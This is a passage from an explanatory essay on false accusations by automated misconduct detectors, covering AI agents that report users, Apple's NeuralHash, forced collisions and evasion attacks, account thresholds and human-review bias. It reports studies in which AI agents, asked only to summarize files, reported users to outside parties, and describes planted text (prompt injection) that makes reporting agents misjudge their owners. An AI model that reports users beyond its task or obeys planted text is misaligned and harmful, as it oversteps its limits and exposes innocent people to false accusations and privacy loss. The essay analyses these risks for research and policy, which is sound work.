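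### Whether an agent should report at all

The main argument for letting AI agents report misconduct is that they see evidence nobody else sees. *AIs as Whistleblowers* makes this argument for AI systems that work inside AI companies. These systems read code, logs and staff messages, and as they take over research, people may no longer understand the work well enough to notice theft or a breach of safety rules. Employees who report wrongdoing also risk their careers. Telling only the user is not enough, because the user may be the one responsible. The essay proposes training agents to weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether they lack context, and whether they can check their suspicions before reporting.

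The essay's best example is a harmless change that looks like misconduct. An agent notices that somebody has removed three test cases from a safety check, with the note "remove flaky tests". It checks the history, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. The essay concedes that agents with little context could produce an enormous number of false positives and that nobody has yet measured how reliable their reports would be. It recommends that companies act on these reports as little as possible until someone has measured their reliability.

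The argument is weaker for an agent on a private phone. A company has a change history, a reporting channel with people who can read the evidence, and staff who have agreed to its rules. If a woman writes to her sister that she could kill their landlord, the agent has no approval record to look up. It could ask the woman whether she meant it, but that would warn her if she did.

Anthropic argues against reporting because current AI systems often see limited or skewed information and often misunderstand what they do see, which makes leaks and serious privacy violations a real danger. It accepts that reporting could in principle help prevent some large-scale harms, but does not consider it generally appropriate for current AI systems.

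A commentary published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, adds that planning a murder and writing a murder mystery can produce much the same notes, and that neither a person nor an AI can reliably infer which one someone is doing. It predicts that the people wrongly reported would often be researchers testing whether an AI detects harmful requests, or curious people asking how a nuclear weapon works, which encyclopedias explain. If so, the errors would fall mainly on people with unusual interests, and an average false positive rate would understate their risk, much as it would understate the portrait photographer's risk from image matching.

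The commentary also predicts that governments will require reporting once they know that agents can do it. Its author recalls an internship at Bell Labs in 1977, when someone worked out how to count the coins that callers lost in pay phones. The manager told everyone never to mention it. The phone company owed that money to callers it could not trace, and in most states such money went to the state. A regulator who knew of the method might have required the company to refit every pay phone to count the lost coins.

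## Allow for people who try to fool the detector

The error rates discussed so far come from content that nobody had altered to mislead a detector. For example, the celebrity portraits that collided under NeuralHash did so by accident. Once a detector's reports can lead to a police visit, some people will try to fool it. Attackers who make innocent content look reportable raise the false positive rate for the people they target, while offenders who make reportable content look innocent lower the sensitivity.

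### Forcing a harmless picture to match

On August 18, 2021, about two weeks after Apple announced its plan to detect abuse images, a developer said that he had extracted NeuralHash from iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it. Another user then produced a collision on purpose, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple replied that this was not the version it would use. The reply did not help much, because Apple planned to ship the final version inside the operating system too, where outside researchers could inspect it and anyone who had extracted the first version could presumably have extracted it as well.

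Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often such an attack works. They made a stand-in list of codes from 20,580 pictures of dogs, then tried to alter 10,000 ordinary photos so that each photo's code exactly matched one on the list. They succeeded with 91%. Many of the altered photos had patches of odd color, sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. In Apple's own test, three in 100 million unaltered photos matched its list, so deliberate alteration made a match very roughly 30 million times as likely.

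The 91% applies to attackers who have the software and can see how it works. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested attackers who could see only the code that each picture received, and limited the number of attempts and how much a picture could change. On 100 photos, the attackers never forced a match with NeuralHash, PhotoDNA or PDQ, Meta's hash function. (By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3%.) Earlier researchers had reported success rates of 83% for PhotoDNA and 100% for PDQ, but they counted two codes as a match even if up to 30% of their bits differed. Madden and colleagues consider this too lenient, since many ordinary edits change less than 10% of the bits and most unrelated pictures differ in more than 30%.

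### From a forced match to a false report

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) was not quite fair when he complained, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, that Apple had thought about the cryptography but never seemed to consider how adversaries might use the whole system. Apple's security review discusses deliberate collisions, and in Apple's design, an attacker who wanted to frame someone would have had to get past several obstacles after forcing a match.

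The attacker would first need to know codes on the real list. Struppek and colleagues already knew the codes they needed because they had made their own. The real list was encrypted, and the system hid from the phone whether a photo had matched, so nobody could have used a phone to test pictures against the list. Encryption would not have stopped a government that helped to compile the list, or an offender who already had listed images, from learning codes on it.

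An attacker would then have to get about 30 of the altered pictures into the victim's iCloud Photos. This threshold protects much less against an attacker than against accidents. Apple's figure of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion assumes that false matches happen by chance. Each additional match required makes such an accident far less likely, but an attacker only has to add one more picture. The victim might, however, notice 30 strange pictures arriving.

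Next, the pictures would have to get past Apple's secret second hash. A little evidence suggests that such a check would work. 9to5Mac reported that Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow looked at the first published pair of colliding pictures with CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and could easily tell them apart. But that was only one pair, its maker had not been trying to fool CLIP, and Apple never opened its actual second hash to outside testing.

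Finally, a reviewer would have to mistake a small copy of each picture for child abuse. One of the photos that Struppek and colleagues altered showed a protest march, which a reviewer would be unlikely to mistake for abuse. Apple said reviewers who saw harmless pictures would leave the account open and pass the matter to its engineers. Review protects people less when a picture is hard to judge without knowing its context.

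These obstacles suggest that forced matches would have added few false reports to Apple's system, though they could have added many false flags. Struppek and colleagues warn that someone could spread altered pictures widely enough to overwhelm the reviewers. They also fear that a government could alter pictures popular among its critics and use the matches to identify who has them. Under Apple's plan, the government would also have needed reviewers to report pictures that did not show abuse, which Apple said it would not allow. A government that ran its own scanning would not face that obstacle.

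None of these checks would help a victim if the planted pictures really were illegal. The match would be correct, and a careful reviewer would confirm it, but the accusation would be false. A detector's error rate does not count these cases, because the mistake is about who put the picture there.

### Content planted for an agent

Someone who wanted an agent to misjudge its owner would face fewer obstacles. An agent judges what a text means, so there is no secret list to discover, and it reads whatever other people send to its owner. If the agent reports on its own, there may also be no account threshold or reviewer. The attacker could plant false evidence, such as messages that make the owner look like a partner in a crime, or a prompt injection, which is text that the model obeys as an instruction although it was only supposed to read it.

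Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not act on its own suspicions, partly because someone may be deceiving it to trigger a harmful intervention. This deception can be hard to detect from within one conversation. The model often can't verify a claim, take time to think or ask a trusted colleague. A human reviewer with the same message could at least wait a day and make a phone call.

In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested reporting agents on 330 invented sets of files from companies, schools and police departments, 27 of which contained nothing to report. The agent's task was only to summarize the documents, but six of ten models sometimes reported users to someone inside or outside the organization. Four of the six did so rarely, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90% of the cases that contained something reportable. The researchers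 then showed that planted text could make a reporting agent overlook things, deceive it, or make it report too much.

Researchers have studied planted text as a defense for people whose employer or government has set an agent to watch them. The over-reporting it can provoke matters most for false accusations, because an outsider who can get text into a user's documents could presumably provoke it too. A success rate in invented workplaces would not carry over to private phones, but the result is enough to show that an agent's error rate on ordinary content is not an upper limit once someone is working against it.

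Planted text can also cause many errors at once. Suppose that an agent falsely reports one innocent person in 100,000 a year, or ten people among a million. Someone writes a message that the agent misreads 1% of the time, and the message spreads to all million phones. The agents would send 10,000 false reports, a thousand times the usual yearly number, perhaps within a few days. This can happen because all the phones run copies of the same model, so one message can exploit the same weakness in each of them, while ordinary errors are scattered among different people and texts.

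### Hiding pictures from a match

Researchers have studied evasion of image matching more than false accusation. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested five common hash functions, and *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight that rely on neural networks. All the researchers used harmless pictures. The table compares these two papers' results with those of the two groups already mentioned.

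| Researchers | Hash functions | What the attacker knew | Pictures that escaped a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues, 2021 | Five, including PDQ | Only the codes | More than 99.9% |
| Struppek and colleagues, 2021 | NeuralHash | The whole function | 98% to 100% |
| Madden and colleagues, 2024 | PDQ | Only the codes, with limited attempts | At most 1% |
| Madden and colleagues, 2024 | NeuralHash | Only the codes, with limited attempts | At most 28% |
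| Madden and colleagues, 2024 | PhotoDNA | Only the codes, with limited attempts | Up to 92% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Eight, including NeuralHash | The whole function | 98.6% on average |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | The same eight | Not the inside of the function | 20.6% on average |

The two studies from 2021 suggest that almost any picture can escape detection. Madden and colleagues argue that such results are unfair to the hash functions because earlier researchers allowed too many attempts or too much damage to the picture. Their own results show that PDQ holds up well under realistic limits, but they concluded that all three functions were notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA.

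The 28% figure for NeuralHash is probably too low for Apple's original design. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the bits changed. If a match requires all 96 bits to agree, changing one bit is enough to evade it. Struppek and colleagues counted any change, and their most successful method still worked on every photo when they required half of the bits to change.

A company could make evasion harder by accepting looser matches, but it would also flag more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated that thresholds loose enough to make their attack difficult would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Even if a million of those were real cases, only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. Sun and colleagues tested one function that attackers without inside knowledge never evaded, but it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the study.

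Better defenses exist. Madden and colleagues randomly changed some of the bits in each code, which cut the highest evasion rate for PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. Sun and colleagues reduced their average evasion rates from 98.6% to 11.8% for attackers with full knowledge, and from 20.6% to 1.3% for the others. But part of their method slightly alters the original picture before publication. Photographers can do that to protect a copyright, but it is impossible for abuse images that offenders have already shared. The other part, which repeats each comparison with small random changes, works on existing pictures. Used alone, it left evasion rates of 43.8% and 18.0% for the same two groups.

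### Why software on the device is easier to study

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, evasion was almost five times as frequent when the attacker knew the whole function. People screened by software on their own phones can extract it, as the developer did with NeuralHash, and test it in private as often as they like. Even if they do not understand the function, they can see the code it gives each picture, which is all the access that Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker had.

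If the software runs on a company's server, an outsider learns at most that an account was closed, perhaps long after the upload. The company can notice a user who keeps submitting slight variations of the same picture, and it can change its software without telling anyone. But the code can leak, as PhotoDNA's did, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel were able to run it. They point out that client-side scanning rules out secrecy from the start, and they say that designing a hash function that withstands people who know how it works is a much harder open problem.

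The same is true of a language model that runs entirely on the user's device. The user could try many versions of a message and see which ones it flags. A model on a server would be harder to study this way, particularly if it did not notify users when it flagged a message.

### What adaptation does to the share of flags that are right

People with something to hide have a reason to adapt to a detector, while most innocent people have none. Let a be the share of offenders who try to evade the detector and e the share of those attempts that succeed. Sensitivity then falls from s to s · (1 − a·e), and the false positive rate f stays where it was. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem this gives

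**odds that a flag is right after adaptation = odds before × (1 − a·e)**

Suppose half of a screen's flags were right before anyone tried to fool it. The next table sets e to each of the two average evasion rates from Sun and colleagues and assumes each person has one picture.

| Offenders who try to evade | Share of flags that are right, attackers know the software | Share of flags that are right, attackers do not |
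| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 34% | 47% |
| 90% | 10% | 45% |

The number of innocent people flagged is the same in every row. The screen gets worse only because it finds fewer offenders, so a company that counted only its false flags would not notice the decline.

Offenders can also adapt without any technical skill by leaving a service that scans. The base rate among the remaining users then falls, and so does the share of flags that are correct. That share would also fall if scanning persuaded people to stop offending, so a decline alone doesn't show that the system has failed.

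Innocent people would have a reason to change their behavior if agents reported private matters. Jeong and colleagues wrote scenarios that include employees who look for another job or support a political cause. In a demonstration, they set up Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork so that it told a doctoral student's supervisor about the student's job offer from a company. People who expected such reports might start hiding ordinary messages, and hiding things would then be weaker evidence of guilt.

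Defenders of scanning reply that many offenders take no precautions. The large number of reports OpenAI sends to NCMEC supports this, since people upload illegal material even though OpenAI says publicly that it scans uploads. But a company's reports include only the people it caught, so the number could look much the same whether a tenth or nine tenths of offenders had learned to avoid detection. A skilled minority could also develop evasion methods for everyone else to use.

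Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect that large-scale use of NeuralHash would flag a substantial number of innocent people, while people who deliberately share illegal images would evade it fairly easily. Both this and the defenders' reply can be true if people who view such images are mostly careless and people who distribute them are mostly careful. Scanning would then find many offenders but miss a disproportionate share of the distributors.

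There seems to be no published estimate of a. Police could help produce one by running the detector on phones they had seized for reasons unrelated to scanning. The share of copies of listed images that it failed to match would be its miss rate in real use, including deliberate evasion. Comparing that with its miss rate on copies that nobody had tried to disguise would show roughly how much offenders had adapted. Police would have to repeat the test from time to time, because offenders can keep adapting.

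## Turn errors per item into errors per person

Most published error rates are per photo, message or conversation, but an accusation falls on a person. Suppose a screen wrongly flags a share f of innocent items. It leaves any one item alone with probability 1 − f and, if the errors are independent, leaves all n of a person's items alone with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore

**chance that an innocent person gets at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

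If a screen wrongly flags one message in a million, a user who writes 10,000 messages a year, or about 27 a day, has just under a 1% chance of a false flag in that year and about a 9.5% chance over ten years. Among a million innocent users, the screen would wrongly flag about 10,000 people in the first year. If one person in 100,000 were a real case and the screen found them all, it would also flag ten real cases, so about 0.1% of the people flagged would be real cases.

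| Items per person per year | One false flag per 10 million items | One per million | One per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

When the result is small, it is almost exactly n·f. If each person sends 10,000 messages a year and one person in 100,000 is a real case, at least half the flagged people are real cases only if f is about one in a billion messages or lower. By the rule of three, showing that f is that low requires testing the screen on about three billion innocent messages without a single error.

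Errors add up over comparisons in the same way. *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection* (Morra and Lamberti, 2019) considers software that compares every picture in a collection with every other. A million pictures make about 500 billion pairs, so an error rate of one in a billion pairs still produces about 500 false alarms.

The formula assumes independent errors, but this matters little when a system acts on a single flag, because a person's chance of at least one false flag can't exceed n·f even if errors are correlated. If the errors are concentrated on a few people, the screen falsely flags fewer people but flags each of them more often. When a system waits for several flags before acting, its protection against false flags depends almost entirely on the errors being independent.

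### Apple's threshold of 30 photos

An account threshold makes a system ignore isolated errors. If false matches are rare and independent, the number in one account follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unconnected events. Its only parameter is the expected number, λ = n·f. The chance of reaching a threshold of t matches is

**1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(t−1)/(t−1)!)**

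For the user with 10,000 messages, λ is 0.01. Requiring two flags instead of one cuts the chance of a false alarm from 1% to one in 20,000, and requiring three cuts it to about one in six million.

Apple used this kind of reasoning for its iCloud plan. It assumed a cautious rate of one false match per million photos, and that every photo library was larger than the largest one in existence. On those assumptions, a threshold of 30 matches kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

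Apple's technology summary gives that chance per year, while its security review gives no period. The count covers everything the account has stored. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a cryptographic protocol in which matches from before and after a list update count together, so an old false match keeps counting. A limit on the chance of ever crossing the threshold also limits the chance in any one year, so if the assumptions hold, the claim holds whether the period is a year or the account's lifetime.

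Apple did not publish the library size it assumed. Educated Guesswork, which thought the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody was attacking the system, pointed out that one could solve for the size but did not do so. With a threshold of 30 matches, the Poisson formula gives a chance of one in a trillion when the expected number of false matches (λ) is 5.8. At one false match per million photos, that means a library of 5.8 million photos. The protocol requires an account to exceed the threshold, so 31 matches may be the right number, which would raise the size to 6.2 million. At 50 photos a day, a library of either size would take more than 300 years to fill.

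| Expected false matches in the account | Photos, at one false match per million | Photos, at one per 1,700 | Chance of 30 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 million | 1,700 | one in 7 × 10³² |
| 5.8 | 5.8 million | 10,000 | one in a trillion |
| 10 | 10 million | 17,000 | one in 4 million |
| 15 | 15 million | 26,000 | one in 2,400 |
| 20 | 20 million | 35,000 | one in 46 |

The third column uses the Belgian study's worst-case rate for celebrity portraits, which no real account would reach. The protection ends abruptly, since raising the expected number of false matches from about 6 to 20 makes a false alarm more than ten billion times as likely.

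Heavy users reach the threshold first. Before Apple released its figures, *Obfuscated Apples*, an analysis by the Canadian research group Open Privacy, assumed a threshold of ten and an average of about 1,300 photos a year. It worked backwards from one in a trillion to a false match rate of one in 2,858 photos. At that rate, a new parent taking 50 photos a day would have had a 6% chance of exceeding the threshold within a year through false matches alone. Apple avoided this problem by basing its calculation on an unrealistically large library instead of an average one.

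### When false matches come in groups

Apple's figure depends on the 30 false matches being independent of one another. But people often take many similar photos of a sleeping baby or a birthday cake, and if one happens to get the same code as a listed image, the others may too. NeuralHash makes this more likely because Apple designed it to give visually similar images the same code.

Apple's protocol would have counted such photos separately. According to Bhowmick and colleagues, a photo that a user's phone and tablet both hold under one identifier counts once, but if the user copies a picture from a USB drive onto two devices, each copy gets its own identifier and both count. The researchers considered several solutions and left the problem to "a mechanism outside of the cryptographic protocol", which they do not describe.

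Personal collections contain a lot of repetition. For *Automatic Triage for a Photo Series* (2016), Chang, Yu and colleagues collected albums from 96 people at a university and found 5,953 series of similar shots containing 15,545 photos, or 2.6 per series. This average understates the repetition because they first deleted near-identical shots taken in bursts and split any series longer than eight. One of the collections that Morra and Lamberti used has 701 personal holiday photos in 107 groups, each showing the same scene or object. The groups average 6.55 photos, but the 4,609 matching pairs imply that the average photo belongs to a group of at least 14. Researchers use this collection to test duplicate detection, so a typical library may contain less repetition.

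Publicly posted photos are a poor substitute because, as Chang and colleagues point out, people usually share only a few good shots from a series. In Morra and Lamberti's annotations of a million Flickr photos, fewer than one in 20 is marked as having a near-duplicate. Groups of near-duplicates can still be very large. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) reports that among more than eight billion Pinterest images, the most common group size was two and the average was six. Group sizes followed a power law, meaning that a small number of groups were enormous.

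False matches also cluster among pictures that do not look alike. In their set of portraits with medium blur, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found eight codes shared by three different pictures and four codes shared by four pictures. If NeuralHash had spread its collisions evenly over codes of the effective length they calculated, the expected number of codes shared by three or more pictures would have been about 0.06, not 12.

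A hypothetical example shows how grouping could change Apple's figure. Suppose each account holds photos of 10,000 different scenes, and the owner photographed one scene in 1,000 at least 30 times. Suppose also that each scene has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching the list, and that when a scene matches, every photo of it matches. The chance that an account contains a falsely matching scene is then 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1%. The chance that the owner photographed that scene at least 30 times is one in 1,000, so one account in 100,000 would cross the threshold by accident. That is 10,000 accounts per billion, ten million times Apple's figure of one in a trillion.

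Nobody has published measurements of these inputs for real libraries, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. With Apple's measured rate of three in 100 million instead of one in a million, the result falls to 300 accounts per billion. The assumption that every photo of a scene matches is probably too strong, since NeuralHash gave the same code to only about 35% of similar portraits in the Belgian study. At 35%, a scene would need about 86 photos to produce 30 matches. If one scene in 10,000 had that many, about 1,000 accounts per billion would cross the threshold. Apple would have flagged these accounts but not yet reported them, since it planned a second hash and human review.

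Grouping also weakens the case for a lower threshold. If false matches were independent, a threshold of only five would keep the chance of falsely flagging an account with 10,000 photos below one in a trillion. Apple called its margin "drastic" and said it might change the threshold after further testing. But if people photograph one scene in ten at least five times, and every copy matches, a threshold of five would falsely flag one account in 1,000, or a million per billion. Most of the protection against repeated photos comes from the 25 matches that Apple requires beyond the first five.

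Counting distinct entries on the list instead of photos would remove most of this risk, because thirty pictures of one cake would count as one match. The encrypted voucher for each photo contained its NeuralHash code, so once an account crossed the threshold, Apple could at least have noticed that all the matches shared a code.

Checking for grouping before that point would have been difficult because Apple designed the system so that neither the phone nor the server could count an account's matches below the threshold. Phones would also have added fake matches to hide the true number. Open Privacy argued that this would hide less than intended. It estimated that an apparent match would be genuine rather than planted 11% of the time for an average account, but 63% of the time for the parent with 50 photos a day. A simpler check would be to run the matching on several thousand complete libraries,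 with their owners' consent, and count false matches per person. If the errors were independent and the libraries similar in size, the variance of those counts would be about equal to their average. Groups of repeated photos would make the variance larger. The three false matches in Apple's test were far too few to show whether errors were grouped.

### Offenders with few files

A threshold also protects some offenders. Someone with 29 listed images could never trigger a threshold of 30, and many offenders with larger collections would escape too because the software misses some copies. The next table assumes that misses are independent and uses two detection rates from the Belgian study, 35% for NeuralHash and 76% for PhotoDNA.

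| Listed images in the account | One match required, 35% of copies found | 30 required, 35% found | 30 required, 76% found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 0.03% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.03% | 99.6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | almost 100% |

If a single match is enough to flag someone, even software that misses two thirds of copies catches almost everyone who has ten. With a threshold of 30 matches, the same software finds almost nobody with 50 images and most people with 100. So Forsyth could be right that Apple would almost certainly catch anyone storing many known pictures, even if its system missed every small collection. Apple's system would have found none of the offenders in the invented population used earlier, because each had only 20 illegal images.

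Apple seems to have accepted this, as it described the aim as finding "collections" of known images. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Open Privacy asked why Apple needed such a high threshold if its error rate was so low, and charitably assumed that it wanted to catch only prolific offenders. The sensitivity of such a system depends on how many listed images each offender keeps in the place it scans, so the estimate needs that distribution and not just a single sensitivity per image.

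### Single messages and an agent's judgement

Thirty matches to known illegal images are stronger evidence than one, because each image could have failed to match. But a threat may be a single message, so a monitor that waited for 30 threats would miss most people who make them. It would also delay a response while someone was in danger, whereas a stored image collection can still be found next month.

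Repeated flags on messages also provide less new information. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the messages of people who use an AI system to write crime fiction, and makes no errors on other innocent users' messages. If one user in 1,000 writes such fiction, the average error rate is one message in 100,000. At 10,000 messages a year, each of these writers receives about 100 false flags and almost certainly passes a threshold of 30, so the screen accuses one innocent user in 1,000. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across all users, each would expect 0.1 flags a year and almost nobody would reach 30. But if a single flag were enough to accuse someone, the evenly spread errors would lead to accusations against 9.5% of users, compared with 0.1% for the concentrated errors.

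In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each independent flag multiplies the odds of a real case by s / f. If the first flag made the second certain, the second leaves the odds unchanged. Flags on thirty violent passages from one novel may therefore raise the odds hardly more than a flag on the first passage alone.

Asking an agent to read an alarming message several times has the same weakness. Suppose it misreads one innocent message in a million. If the misreadings were all random, a second reading would remove almost all of them. But if a tenth of them came from messages the model always misunderstands, no number of readings would bring the rate below one in ten million. A different model might help, unless it had learned the same mistake from similar training data. An agent could instead require several kinds of evidence, such as a threat, a weapon purchase and a search for the target's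 address. These are less closely connected than 30 messages, but a novelist doing research might produce two of the three, and the agent would have to examine much more of every user's life.

Apple's Communication Safety, the nudity check for children's devices, judges single new images without a threshold. In the 2021 design, according to the same security review, the system notified parents only if the child was under 13, the parents had asked for notifications, and the child continued after two warnings. If the classifier was wrong, the parents could see on the child's phone that the picture was harmless.

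## Add human review and work the whole estimate

Human review is a second test, which a company gives only to people whom its software has already flagged. Reviewers make both kinds of error, because they dismiss some real cases and uphold some false flags. Let s₁ and f₁ again be the software's sensitivity and false positive rate, and s₂ and f₂ the shares of correct and false flags that reviewers uphold. Review then adds one more factor to the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

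**odds that a report is right = odds of a real case × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂)**

The next table shows a one-year estimate for a billion users. Every input is an assumption. One person in 100,000 is a real case that year. The software flags 90% of real cases and 0.1% of innocent users, and reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. Each person counts once, however many of their items the software flags.

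| | Real cases | Innocent people | Share that are real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by software | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported after review | 8,550 | about 10,000 | 46% |

The software flags about 111 innocent people for each real case it finds. Reviewers clear 99% of those innocent people and mistakenly dismiss 450 real cases, yet slightly more than half of the remaining reports are still about innocent people. Together, the software and the reviewers miss 1,450 of the 10,000 real cases.

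The estimate assumes very accurate reviewers, whose error rates would put them above 0.99 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for lie detectors. The median laboratory result on that index was 0.86. The reviewers would also have to stay that accurate on a queue in which only one flag in 112 is right. Psychological research suggests they could err in either direction, because people who look for something rare tend to miss it, and people who check a machine's suggestions tend to accept them.

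### Rare cases in a long queue

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

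*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other things about as well as when they were common, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Most of the studies used targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%, where the rate in the reviewers' queue would be.

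A reviewer who demands more evidence upholds fewer false flags, but also fewer real cases. In the standard model of such decisions, a reviewer who went from upholding 95% of real cases to 70%, while staying equally good at telling real cases from false flags, would go from upholding 1% of false flags to about 0.03%. The billion-user system would then send 6,300 correct reports and about 280 false ones, so 96% of its reports would be right. It would also miss 2,250 more real cases than before, but a company that published only the share of its reports that were right would seem to have improved.

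Reviewers could also drift the other way and uphold more flags. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without such feedback, they widened a category as its members became rarer. This widening has not reliably appeared in visual search, but deciding whether a message counts as a threat is more like sorting, and a reviewer may never learn how a police referral ended. In the same model, reviewers who relaxed their standard until they upheld 99% of real cases would also uphold 5% of false flags. The system would then send 8,910 correct reports and 50,000 false ones, so only 15% of its reports would be right.

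*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

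Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Someone who reviews flagged chats has an easier task in one respect, because the software can point to the suspicious passage. But the reviewer's attention can still drift after a hundred harmless flags.

### Items that software has already marked

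Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people with a negative view of AI also changed more annotations that were already right, but were still more accurate overall.

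The size of the bias varies a great deal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft with advice from a decision aid. The two groups switched to a wrong answer on its advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%.

Reviewers of AI-generated product videos deferred far more. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), an AI judge marked apparent errors in how the videos showed the product, and five reviewers accepted 75% of its findings. Only 46% of the findings were right when compared with labels from people who hadn't seen them. If those blind labels were correct and typical, the reviewers must have accepted at least 54% of the wrong findings, because accepting every right one would account for only 46 of the 75 points. But the judge may have found real errors that the blind labellers missed. If reviewers in the billion-user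 system upheld 54% of false flags, they would send about 540,000 false reports, and fewer than 2% of all reports would be right.

That is probably too pessimistic for people who decide whether to call the police. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Professional training does not remove every bias, though. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, moderators judged headlines they had seen before to be more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true.

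A company can at least avoid making the bias worse. If a reviewer can report someone with one click but has to write a justification to dismiss a flag, the extra effort pushes the reviewer toward reporting.

Reviewers also get the innocent material that is hardest to tell from real violations. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, a representative sample from a single day in 2022, and found that 0.29% were hateful. The best classifiers could not separate these cleanly at any cutoff, but the 3.2% of tweets they ranked highest included about half of the hateful ones. A reviewer who read only those tweets would find that about one in 22 was hateful. Many of the others would be rude without attacking a protected group, or would quote hateful language to discuss it. Even the human annotators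 agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful.

### How often specialists disagree

The best evidence on the people who judge suspected child abuse images comes from the Dutch National Police. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) had two of the force's specialists classify 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. The specialists could not see earlier votes for about half of the files. They agreed on 89.4% of these, compared with 97.1% when they could see the votes. Rottier and colleagues warn that the higher figure may partly reflect reviewers following earlier votes.

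Agreement does not show who was right, but whenever two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 10.6% of files therefore means that the specialists were wrong on at least 5% of files on average, and more if they sometimes made the same mistake. Two independent reviewers with the error rates assumed for the billion-user system would disagree on at most 9.5% of files, whatever the mix of real and innocent ones. The estimate therefore assumes reviewers slightly better than these specialists, although the police had picked the files to cover a wide range of ages and severity.

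In a discussion afterwards, the specialists explained their disagreements. Often one had recognized a harmless-looking picture as part of a known abuse series and the other had not. They also disagreed about the age of the person shown, and about whether a pose was sexual or a parent had photographed a child at play. One said they would not classify a file as abuse when unsure of the age, but the two differed on how sure they had to be. A company's reviewers would have fewer clues than the police, because they might see a single picture from a stranger's phone without the rest of the series.

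A second opinion can help greatly if it is independent. If two reviewers with the assumed error rates both had to uphold a flag, and their errors were unrelated, the system would send about 8,120 correct reports and 100 false ones, so 99% would be correct. If the second reviewer saw the first one's verdict and agreed with 90% of the mistaken verdicts, there would still be about 9,000 false reports, and the share of correct reports would rise only from 46% to about 48%.

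Rottier and colleagues studied five organizations that keep lists of known abuse images, and most let reviewers see at least some information about earlier votes. One had cut its reviewers from three to two because the third added little and because each extra viewing exposes another person to the material. In the Dutch experiment, even though reviewers could see earlier votes, at least one of the three disagreed on about 8% of the files.

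OpenAI describes two stages of human review for threats of violence. Trained staff first assess a flag in context and can dismiss it. They escalate serious cases for a more detailed investigation that uses structured criteria. The investigators presumably know that a colleague found the case worrying, so the two stages are not fully independent, though the second may bring in more evidence.

### Changing one input at a time

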